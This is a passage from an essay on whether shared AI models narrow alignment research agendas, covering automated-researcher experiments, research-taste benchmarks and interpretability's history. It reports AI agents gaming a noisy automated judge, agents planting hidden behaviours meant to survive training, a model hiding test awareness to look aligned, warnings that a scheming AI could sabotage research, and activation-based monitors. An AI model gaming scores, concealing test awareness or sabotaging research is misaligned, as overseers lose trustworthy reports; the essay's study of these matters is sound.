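Anthropic's next large experiment, published in August 2026, makes convergence look less harmful. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small models to avoid ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 then read the survey, proposed training methods, tested them and posted the results to a forum and leaderboard.

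Chen and colleagues scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and they took the geometric mean across them, so a method scored zero on a fault if even one benchmark did not improve. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

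While doing this, the agents kept proposing similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published technique. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one of two answers over the other. Anthropic says the agents mostly converged on methods already favoured in the research literature. But on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began by training models to imitate good answers, then switched to training on preferences once that scored better.

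Across the ten faults, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the agents explored and how well they did. Runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, and the paper describes this exploratory phase as the productive part. That is weak evidence that variety helps, because almost any search makes its easiest gains early. On average, variety also fell only slightly over a run, so the drop can't explain much of the slowdown.

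Chen and colleagues then tested whether people could steer the agents in better directions. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. The agents started from one of these ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs performed about equally well.

On jailbreaks, they also compared teams whose five agents each started with a different human idea, teams that shared one human idea, and teams with none, running each setup seven times. Starting with five different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.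 The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but well within the margin of error.

This seems to contradict the April result, in which vague hints kept agents apart and helped them. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The August agents used a newer model, all read the same literature survey, and received detailed proposals that they were told to implement first but could drop later. Perhaps most importantly, researchers had already worked out decent methods for jailbreaks, so the agents could find a good approach without much exploration. Fewer such methods existed for weak-to-strong supervision. If this explanation is right, early convergence does little harm where the literature already contains a good answer and more where it does not, though neither experiment tested that.

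The human ideas may also have been too similar to the agents' own. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. For sycophancy, language models rated the novelty of the human ideas at 36 out of 100 and that of the agents' winning method at 39. Some of the agents' convergence therefore probably reflects what anyone who knew the literature would try.

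But the methods the agents usually chose were not always the best available. When Chen and colleagues approved only proposals that a judge considered surprising, the winning methods matched the usual score on power seeking and beat it on sycophancy. They then tested these methods with Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to try to bring out bad behaviour in models. The surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was worse. Convergence can therefore leave better methods undiscovered, but two split results are not enough to tell how often.

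The August study also had more success than the April one with a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate the improvement. Still, the result suggests that agents' methods can sometimes work outside small models, despite the earlier failure.

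### Reruns that found the same evidence

If agents share strong leanings, repeated runs of a whole project should turn out much the same. Arcadia Impact's alignment team runs groups of four to six Claude agents on research tasks. It described three cases in August 2026, repeated two of them, and found the runs "surprisingly reproducible".

In one case, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training would not remove it. The official test was too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests, improved their methods against those, and arrived at a correct and useful result. In a rerun with one agent fewer, the new team also decided that the test was too easy, built stronger attacks and tried equivalent strategies, so the two teams converged on sensible behaviour.

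The most open-ended task had no good test. Arcadia Impact told the agents to collect evidence and write a blog post for the claim that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. How the agents argued for the claim matters here, but the posts are no evidence that it is true, because Arcadia Impact chose it in advance.

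The first run used Claude Fable 5, and the rerun used Claude Opus 4.8 with a different number of agents and more time. Both teams of agents examined Inspect, a software framework for evaluating models, and noticed that one of its test suites had a Claude model written into the code. Without anyone suggesting it, both then calculated what share of the changes to Inspect had Claude as their author and made this their main evidence.

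Two teams chose the same unusual statistic, which is striking because there are many other ways to argue for such a claim, such as surveying researchers or tracing when particular phrases entered their writing. But this is only one coincidence, between two models from the same company, on a task where the agents spent most of their effort resubmitting drafts to a noisy automated judge. Arcadia Impact acknowledges that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this resubmitting. After a restart wiped its context, one agent in the rerun instead gathered and analysed posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

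The eight runs in *Fork-and-Flush*, by contrast, appeared to explore different regions of the possible solutions. Both convergence and divergence can occur if each run commits early to an approach and then mostly refines it. Reruns will look alike if the model strongly favours one first approach, but will differ by chance if it is about equally likely to choose any of several. Independent runs would preserve that chance variety better than a team with a shared leaderboard. In another of Arcadia Impact's cases, one agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. But isolation can also worsen results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the share of the safety gap it closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they tried this only once.

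### From a scored problem to the choice of an agenda

In the Anthropic experiments, people had already chosen weak-to-strong supervision as the problem and PGR as the measure of success, which is the decision critics worry about most. All eleven method families use that problem and measure. Even at the maximum diversity of 3.17 bits, all nine agents would be working on one agenda, and none would be asking whether a weak model is a good stand-in for a human overseer. An agent-foundations researcher might consider that question more important.

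Scores also help agents drop a bad idea they share. If all five agents working on jailbreaks favour a poor method, they soon see its results on the leaderboard and can switch, as they did in the August study. Research agendas have no leaderboard, so correlated errors in choosing one could go uncorrected for much longer. Anthropic calls the problem it studied unusually well suited to automation and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

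Experiments with looser tasks hint at what to expect. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, using five agent designs and five language models. Each agent received five related papers and instructions to propose something new. Within a research area, the ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers, and they stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. Comparing ideas from different models closed only about a third of the gap in spread. Part of the difference may come from the format, since generated proposals tend to resemble each other in style. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

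Even these agents received a topic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more direction by supplying the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

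The agents handled the engineering well and proposed hypotheses much like the researchers' own first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours, although automated reviewers kept finding serious flaws. The researchers rejected both agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

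This is a small study, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. But it identifies a problem that scored tasks can hide. Starting with the obvious ideas does little harm if a researcher can recognise when they have failed and think of something else. Choosing an agenda requires choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't do either by trying to raise a score.

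Arcadia Impact's hidden-behaviour task is the best counterexample, because its agents did their most useful work after the official score stopped guiding them. But they still knew what they were trying to build and could test whether it survived further training. Wen and colleagues suggest that if agents find a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, researchers could use it to train agents that judge less measurable work, such as scoping a research project. That training would still need some weak judgements to start from, and alignment researchers disagree about what those should be.

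## How could shared models push out unconventional agendas?

An unconventional agenda can lose support without anyone deciding against it. The critics' argument for how shared models might cause this has several steps:

1. Models suggest what their training favours.
2. Unconventional agendas make up little of the text that models learn from, so models rarely suggest them.
3. Researchers take up the suggestions.
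4. Models also help rewrite and judge proposals, which makes unusual ones more ordinary or gives them low scores.
5. The resulting papers train later models, which favour the familiar agendas even more.

Experiments support the claim about training fairly well, though mostly on tasks much simpler than research. There is only indirect evidence that researchers take up models' suggestions and that models judge unusual work poorly. For alignment, the feedback into later models is still conjecture.

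### Why training favours familiar answers

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Let q(x) be how often the text continues with x in a given context, and p(x) the probability the model gives to x. Training minimises

L = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

which is lowest when p equals q. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce the frequencies in its text. Suppose that 99% of the passages recommending an alignment project recommend testing and retraining models, and 1% recommend agent foundations. The model would then suggest agent foundations to about one researcher in a hundred. That is rare but proportionate, and it wouldn't shrink the agenda by itself.

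Developers then post-train the model. They usually begin by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good answers. After that, people or other models compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In a common version of this preference training, the ideal result is

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the familiar suggestion earns one point more than the unusual one and β is 0.5, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. They go from 99 to 1 to roughly 730 to 1. If the raters preferred unusual suggestions, the same formula would make those more common, so the effect depends on what they reward.

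In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) looked for this narrowing in ten open models. ("Alignment" in the title means post-training, not the research field.) In one task, people had picked which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice, which made it possible to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. Murthy and colleagues then simulated populations with each model by varying its prompts or the randomness of its answers.

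No model came close to human diversity overall. Models trained on human or AI preferences were mostly as diverse as versions without that training or less so, although the Gemma models were an exception in one condition. Putting unrelated, shuffled text in the prompt increased diversity more than giving the model different personas.

Much of the sameness may arise before post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed two families of open models through successive stages of training. Answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after the models had learned to follow instructions, and later preference training increased the similarity only a little.

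Fortier and colleagues tested whether instruction training had created the sameness by fine-tuning a small model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers and never to a sandwich. It took five to seven copies of the example for the model to learn the sandwich comparison. But a single copy was enough to make a comparison dominant on most topics when the model already tended to use it.

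They also tested base models, which have had no post-training. One model gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm, when simply asked to complete a metaphor about time. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", its answer was a river 87% of the time.

The two studies are compatible. Models seem to learn default answers from the text they are first trained on, and post-training brings these out and sometimes strengthens them. This would also help explain why models from different companies share defaults, since the companies use much of the same text. Adding a few examples of unusual work probably wouldn't fix the problem. But the defaults can change, since Claude's fifth generation gave more varied one-word answers than its predecessors in Parikh's census.

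Neither study tested research ideas, and Fortier and colleagues worked mostly with metaphors on five topics. Their preliminary analysis found that an answer's frequency in the training text didn't by itself predict whether it would dominate, so we can't assume that models will suggest whatever most papers are about.

### Models may know an agenda and still not suggest it

Defenders are often right that models have learned about a lot of obscure work, and a researcher who asks about a small agenda by name may get a good summary of it. But the model may never mention that agenda to someone who asks what to work on next. Similarly, the base model that Fortier and colleagues tested could compare time to a worm, but whether it did depended on how the request was worded.

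*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives the defenders some support. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers the same research communities published in 2026. Taken together, a model's proposals could cite as wide a range of work as the community did, and they took up its tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches researchers went on to pursue. The models therefore had less trouble finding the directions a community works on than turning them into good plans. However, the comparison used only published papers, so an agenda with five researchers and few publications would hardly affect the result.

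Models may also be less useful to researchers working on unusual agendas. In a discussion of *LLMs for alignment research* on the Alignment Forum, one participant suggested that models weren't much help to alignment experts because the field is too specialised to have much relevant training data. Another found this plausible for philosophical and conceptual work, but noted that many safety researchers also do a lot of ordinary mathematics and machine learning. The discussion took place when a chatbot built for the field still ran on GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

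If some gap remains, it could change the field even if no model suggests a research direction. In an interview with Scientific American, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of a "monoculture of knowing". AI tools can answer only certain kinds of question, and they make the people who ask those questions more productive, so a field may shift towards questions that suit the tools. If AI doubled the output of the 500 people in iterative alignment and did nothing for the five who work on aligning to context, the smaller group's share of their combined output would fall from about 1% to 0.5%, even though nobody had changed direction.

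AI could also push out unconventional agendas by helping the researchers who use it become leaders sooner, since leaders influence what junior researchers work on. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, which summarises the study by Hao and colleagues, reports that scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't. But more ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and "using AI" in that study mostly meant using older data-analysis methods.

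### Do researchers take up the suggestions?

Researchers can certainly ignore what models suggest, and if they do, the suggestions won't push out unconventional agendas. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt AI hypotheses that resembled their own ideas, which should protect people who already have an agenda. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* describes a way of working in which the researcher still comes up with the ideas while agents do most of the literature review, coding and analysis.

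The literature review affects which ideas researchers have. They can reject a bad suggestion much more easily than they can notice that a summary has left out an obscure paper. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that AI search and summarising can favour prestigious sources, reinforce the default way of framing a problem and drop the conditions under which a claim holds. It describes possible effects and doesn't measure how many papers or framings a field actually loses.

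Grant proposals offer the best field evidence. Proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to recently funded work. Using chatbots to polish finished abstracts could make different projects sound alike, but it probably doesn't explain this result. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite existing abstracts, the abstracts' average distinctiveness hardly changed.

That makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that AI influenced the projects themselves. Investigators may use chatbots earlier and more heavily than the rewriting test did. Measuring how often researchers adopt a model's suggestions would require comparing their plans before and after they asked it, preferably with a control group that had no model.

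In *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture* (2026), Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden argue that the narrowing has already begun in the social and behavioural sciences. Conferences, journals and funding calls increasingly favour work on generative AI, and many academics now call themselves AI researchers. The resulting work is growing more uniform in its questions, framing, methods and evaluation. They describe this as a feedback loop that institutions can interrupt.

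This account describes well how fashions spread, but it fits incentives better than a shared prior. A psychologist who adds an "AI angle" to get a grant may never have asked a model for advice. Alignment researchers all study AI anyway, so the concern about uniform framing applies to alignment more easily than the concern about topics.

Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* similarly suggests that language models are worsening an old problem, which it calls the "genre-fication" of research. On this view, much of the pressure toward standard projects would exist without AI.

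### How a question can change without anyone rejecting it

In an invented example, an agent-foundations researcher is thinking about a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's wishes. As the machine learns more, it starts to describe people as patterns of brain activity, and nothing in that description corresponds neatly to a wish. The researcher asks a model what it would mean for the machine to still have the same goal.

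The researcher accepts the model's suggestion to make the question concrete by asking whether a system keeps pursuing its goal when its surroundings change, since this seems easier to think about. The model then cites a large literature on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. It proposes training a small agent to collect coins, changing the environment and counting how often the agent still collects them. By the end of the afternoon, the researcher has working code and a draft proposal for a benchmark of goal stability.

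Every suggestion was reasonable, and the benchmark may be worth building, but it assumes an answer to the researcher's question of what makes two goals the same when the concepts behind them have changed. The experimenter decides what counts as a coin both before and after the change, so an agent that scores 90% has kept its goal only by the experimenter's definition.

The original framing is gone, although nobody argued against it. A reviewer would see a sensible empirical project, and a later survey might count the researcher as having chosen to switch agendas.

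A human colleague could have steered the conversation the same way, but colleagues have different habits. One might have turned the question into mathematics, another into philosophy of language, and a third might have insisted on leaving it alone. If many researchers bring their odd questions to models with the same habits, the questions may all become the same kind of benchmark.

How often this happens is unknown. The rewriting test by Qian and colleagues is only partly reassuring, because it started from finished abstracts that already had a framing. It also measured averages, which could stay the same even if a few rare framings disappeared.

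### Can models judge safety proposals?

A model that judges research proposals poorly could do harm even if researchers chose their agendas without AI help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The study began with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals and wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

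From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers' scores would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, but only 48% at its low-effort setting. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

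With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank models reliably. The human figure also calls for caution, because researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, critics pointed out that the models hadn't had a chance to discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

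Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research taste. A model's estimate of which of two proposals was better shifted by as much as 25 percentage points when their order changed. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

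That bias might even help the researcher with the unusual question. The model that evaluates the benchmark proposal may detect that the proposal no longer answers the original question, but only if the model is also given that question.

*Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models in science, concludes that models used as evaluators remain weak at assessing novelty. This is a concern because an unconventional agenda often begins with an unusual choice of problem.

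None of this shows that models are biased against unconventional agendas. A judge that guesses at random is as likely to favour an odd proposal as a standard one. The danger is greater when many funders use the same judge. Suppose each of five funders has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good but strange proposal. All five will reject it about 3% of the time if they decide independently, but half the time if they all follow one model's verdict.

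A model that did well on TASTE could cause a different problem, because the ten researchers all do empirical work and compared only proposals for empirical projects. A model with a perfect score would have learned this group's preferences, which may be a poor guide to agent foundations or to aligning to context. One of the benchmark's creators expects labs to use it to choose between ways of training models. That could make models better at judging mainstream safety work, but also more confident in applying its standards elsewhere.

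### Papers that train the next model

The last step in the argument turns a temporary bias into a lasting one. Suppose that an agenda accounts for a share s of a field's papers, and that models suggest it at k times that rate. If a fraction a of researchers follow the models' suggestions and the rest choose as before, the agenda's share of the next round of papers is

s_next = s × [1 − a(1 − k)]

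Suppose an agenda has 1% of the papers and models suggest it half as often as its share warrants (k = 0.5). After five rounds, its share falls to about 0.24% if half of researchers follow the suggestions, and to about 0.77% if only a tenth do. The agenda's share grows if models suggest it more often than its share warrants.

This toy model assumes that each generation of AI learns only from the newest papers, when in reality older ones remain available, and that nobody deliberately revives a declining agenda. But it shows how much the outcome depends on the fraction of researchers who follow suggestions, which the studies so far have not measured for alignment.

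*Scientific slop* describes a version of this loop in genetics. AI systems generate hypotheses likely to get published, the results enter databases, and later systems learn from them. Researchers may then see the same claim in many places and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The article compares this to model collapse, in which systems trained on their own output amplify their biases and lose variety.

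In genetics, there is eventually an outside test of the loop, because a drug aimed at the wrong target will fail in living organisms. The disputed parts of alignment have no comparable test. For now, though, the genetic case is a warning about what could happen, not a measurement of the effect in either field.

### Could researchers absorb a model's opinions about safety?

Researchers talk to models for hours a day, often about AI safety. Some people in alignment worry that researchers may gradually adopt the models' opinions on which risks are serious or which methods work. If so, a model could change the field's agendas even if researchers never ask it for a project.

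Alignment researchers would be in an awkward position if the models they study also shaped their views. A company decides how its model responds to questions about safety, and might unintentionally train it to give answers that favour the company's own methods. Researchers at other organisations could then absorb that preference from a tool they use mainly for coding.

Direct evidence would have to show that researchers' opinions moved toward those of the model they used. None of the studies described so far tested this. Arcadia Impact's agents argued for the hypothesis because they were instructed to, and their main statistic shows only that people use Claude to write code.

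Finding that researchers agree with Claude wouldn't confirm the hypothesis either, because Claude learned from their papers and forum posts and may have taken its views from them. A better test would randomly assign researchers to models that give different opinions on, say, the value of interpretability, and ask for the researchers' own views beforehand and again several months later. Until someone does this, the hypothesis is plausible but unproven.

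### Shouldn't poor ideas lose support?

Defenders can accept every step of the argument and still deny that it describes a harm. A field has limited money and people, and many unusual ideas are unusual because they are bad. Some alignment researchers who want more new agendas similarly say that a randomly generated idea will almost never satisfy the known constraints on a solution. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* criticizes AI filters but also says that science needs some way to keep out unreliable claims.

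The expert reviews in *IdeaTaste* support this reply. Reviewers compared AI proposals with real 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. *IdeaTaste* concludes that these proposals were weaker directions rather than opportunities that people had missed.

But these ideas came from models, and no person had pursued them. An unconventional agenda in alignment usually has at least a few researchers who have spent years on its problems and can explain why they think the mainstream is mistaken, so the low ratings are weak evidence about such agendas. Expected success also depends on what a reviewer counts as success, and agent-foundations researchers disagree about that with people working on iterative alignment.

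The reply is therefore most convincing within an agenda that has accepted tests. A model that discourages someone from trying a training method that has failed repeatedly probably saves time. The reply is much less convincing when the model is choosing between agendas, where an idea may lose support only because it was rare in the training text or hard to turn into a benchmark.

Human reviewers make such mistakes too, so critics need to show that models make them more often or make the same ones everywhere. A funder could test this by giving the same proposals to several models and several independent human panels. If the models rejected the same unconventional proposals while the panels disagreed about them, critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

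## Does convergence on promising directions speed progress?

Convergence can speed progress if the people who converge can tell whether the direction is working. When ten groups pursue unrelated agendas, each has to build its own tools, and few outsiders know enough to check its results. If they share a problem and its tools, a second group can repeat the first group's experiment on another model, and a third can build on the results that replicated. A newcomer can download the code and contribute within weeks, without first spending a year learning how one researcher thinks.

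### A paradigm needs a result

Some alignment researchers think that people in a field without shared framings should put a lot of effort into explaining their own, so that ideas spread and a paradigm eventually forms. Others reply that this gets Kuhn wrong. In his account, an approach becomes a paradigm because it beats its competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute, not because researchers swap framings until they agree on a weighted average. On this view, someone with a developed approach should find out which problems other camps consider important and solve one of them.

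The second view fits Kuhn's example better, since Franklin won over the electricians by explaining a device that none of them could ignore. It also distinguishes two effects that AI models might have on alignment research. If they lead researchers to describe their work in the same terms, the field becomes more uniform without a new result, and there is no reason to expect faster progress. But if they draw many people to the same problem, and one of them solves it well enough to convince the sceptics, the convergence that follows is what a young field needs.

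An impressive result can unite the camps only if they recognise some of the same problems. If the ideals behind alignment compete as much as Jha and colleagues think, such a result might unite the people who worry about takeover and leave everyone else unmoved.

### Do alignment researchers add up?

Even a good shared direction speeds progress only if adding people helps. One well-known argument in the field is that alignment researchers don't "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a skilled team cuts the time a job takes to about a quarter. According to this argument, each newcomer with enough vision to lead alignment research starts a new direction, which doesn't help the existing researchers. Assistants and operational support might double one leader's pace, but not much more.

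The argument uses a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study. Four leaders whose work stacked would finish in seven and a half years, while four leaders, or even 40, whose work didn't stack would take the full 30. In practice, adding people helps somewhat even without stacking, because approaches differ in length and one of the new people may have a shorter one.

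This argument is more a reason for pessimism about speed than a case for or against convergence. The researcher who made it thinks it is healthy for leaders to spread out, because the space of approaches is huge and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Attempts to get several leaders to head work in the same direction had failed.

One reply is that work on some agendas does accumulate. Interpretability and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge) have both grown quickly, with several groups working on each. On this view, a direction may not be very productive if someone has pursued it for years without persuading anyone to join, whereas promising directions attract more researchers. The accompanying recommendation is for researchers to judge for themselves which agendas are plausible, but defer more to others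 when choosing among them. As AI improves, the risks should also become clearer and theoretical ideas easier to test, which would make the work easier to divide.

The growth of interpretability shows that people can work on it in parallel, but the two sides disagree about whether they are making progress on alignment. Momentum is also weaker evidence that a direction is productive than it used to be, because a direction that models recommend will attract people either way.

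AI agents may build on each other's work better than people do, because copies of one model share intuitions and none has a private vision to pursue. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment reused each other's code, but without different starting points they converged on a few kinds of idea.

### Work that people can check

The April agents also had a score that showed them what worked. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it predicts anything new, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs, so they have to evaluate the work mostly by thinking about it. People have a much weaker record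 of reaching agreement in these fields than in the other two kinds of research.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, and calls this part empirical alignment research. If someone announces a better test for deception, doubters can try it on their own models. But if someone argues that we couldn't learn much about a far more intelligent model from any test on current ones, there is no obvious experiment to run.

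The best argument for concentrating on empirical work first is that it could improve how people evaluate all other work. Carlsmith proposes using automated empirical researchers for this. For example, they could train models on tasks that people can check and study how the models behave on tasks that people can't. If that went well, people could trust AI with more of the conceptual work, so years of narrow empirical research would also help other agendas.

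Much depends on how well such methods work for difficult research. Carlsmith finds it hard to see them enabling ordinary crowdworkers to judge new research in string theory, and warns that a scheming AI might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. The plan also assumes that the empirical agenda addresses roughly the right questions, which its critics dispute.

### Interpretability: results that built on each other

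Interpretability is a good place to look for the benefits and costs of convergence, because so many people converged on it. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay sceptical of other alignment work, called it probably the most broadly respected direction in alignment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, smaller safety organisations and several universities. Researchers in most other parts of alignment would struggle to agree on a list of open problems.

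One result of this concentration is a tool that translates a model's activations into English. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent information while it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models to read them. The first model describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original.

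The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, but they grew more informative as it progressed in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team supported these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool outperformed the baselines.

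The work builds on earlier research, and others can build on it in turn. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for sharing interpretability tools, lists three earlier groups whose work the method builds on. The team released its training code and translators for popular open models, and outsiders can train their own translators and submit them to the platform. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools of this kind were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

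*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the translator may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Checking the findings with other methods answers this objection for the published cases, but a monitor has to work when nobody is checking each description. We also don't know how much the number of people in interpretability contributed to progress, because nobody can rerun the past few years with half as many.

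### Interpretability: a method that disappointed

Much of the field's effort had gone into a different method, the sparse autoencoder. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that is right, studying neurons directly is nearly hopeless. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to re-express the network's activations as a combination of cleaner features, only a few of which are active at once.

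Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the original activations for a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but the team later admitted in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that nobody knew how small the error had to be before the method became useful.

Sparse autoencoders showed signs of trouble at the time. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at one layer of a language model usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Almost all papers reported the loss on a linear scale, which made the damage look small.

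The team learned much more when it tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built on sparse features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The method also did poorly at making models forget things. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%, but only because it recognised the tests. Partly suppressing this recognition brought the rate back to about 8%. The best way to suppress it was to subtract a single direction, derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, from the model's activations, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

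Google DeepMind still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but no longer thinks they justify the field's level of investment. It has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, though it says others may reasonably keep trying. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding a model's mechanisms and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

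Part of the reason was disappointment that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes new needs. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Several models had also broken into real computer systems, and researchers needed to work out why.

Concentration arguably still helped, since with so many groups testing one method, the field found that method's limits in a few years. But Google DeepMind believes it would have progressed much faster if it had used practical tasks from the start. More people improving the same reconstruction score would not have made up for the lack of practical tasks.

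The field may also have gone wrong earlier. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence, which included a circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of nobody who has published one.

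Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model where the idea began. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design and found that 99% to 100% of neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of a 32-billion-parameter language model, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence from Goodfire, including that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

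Other researchers are unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on what counts as one job.

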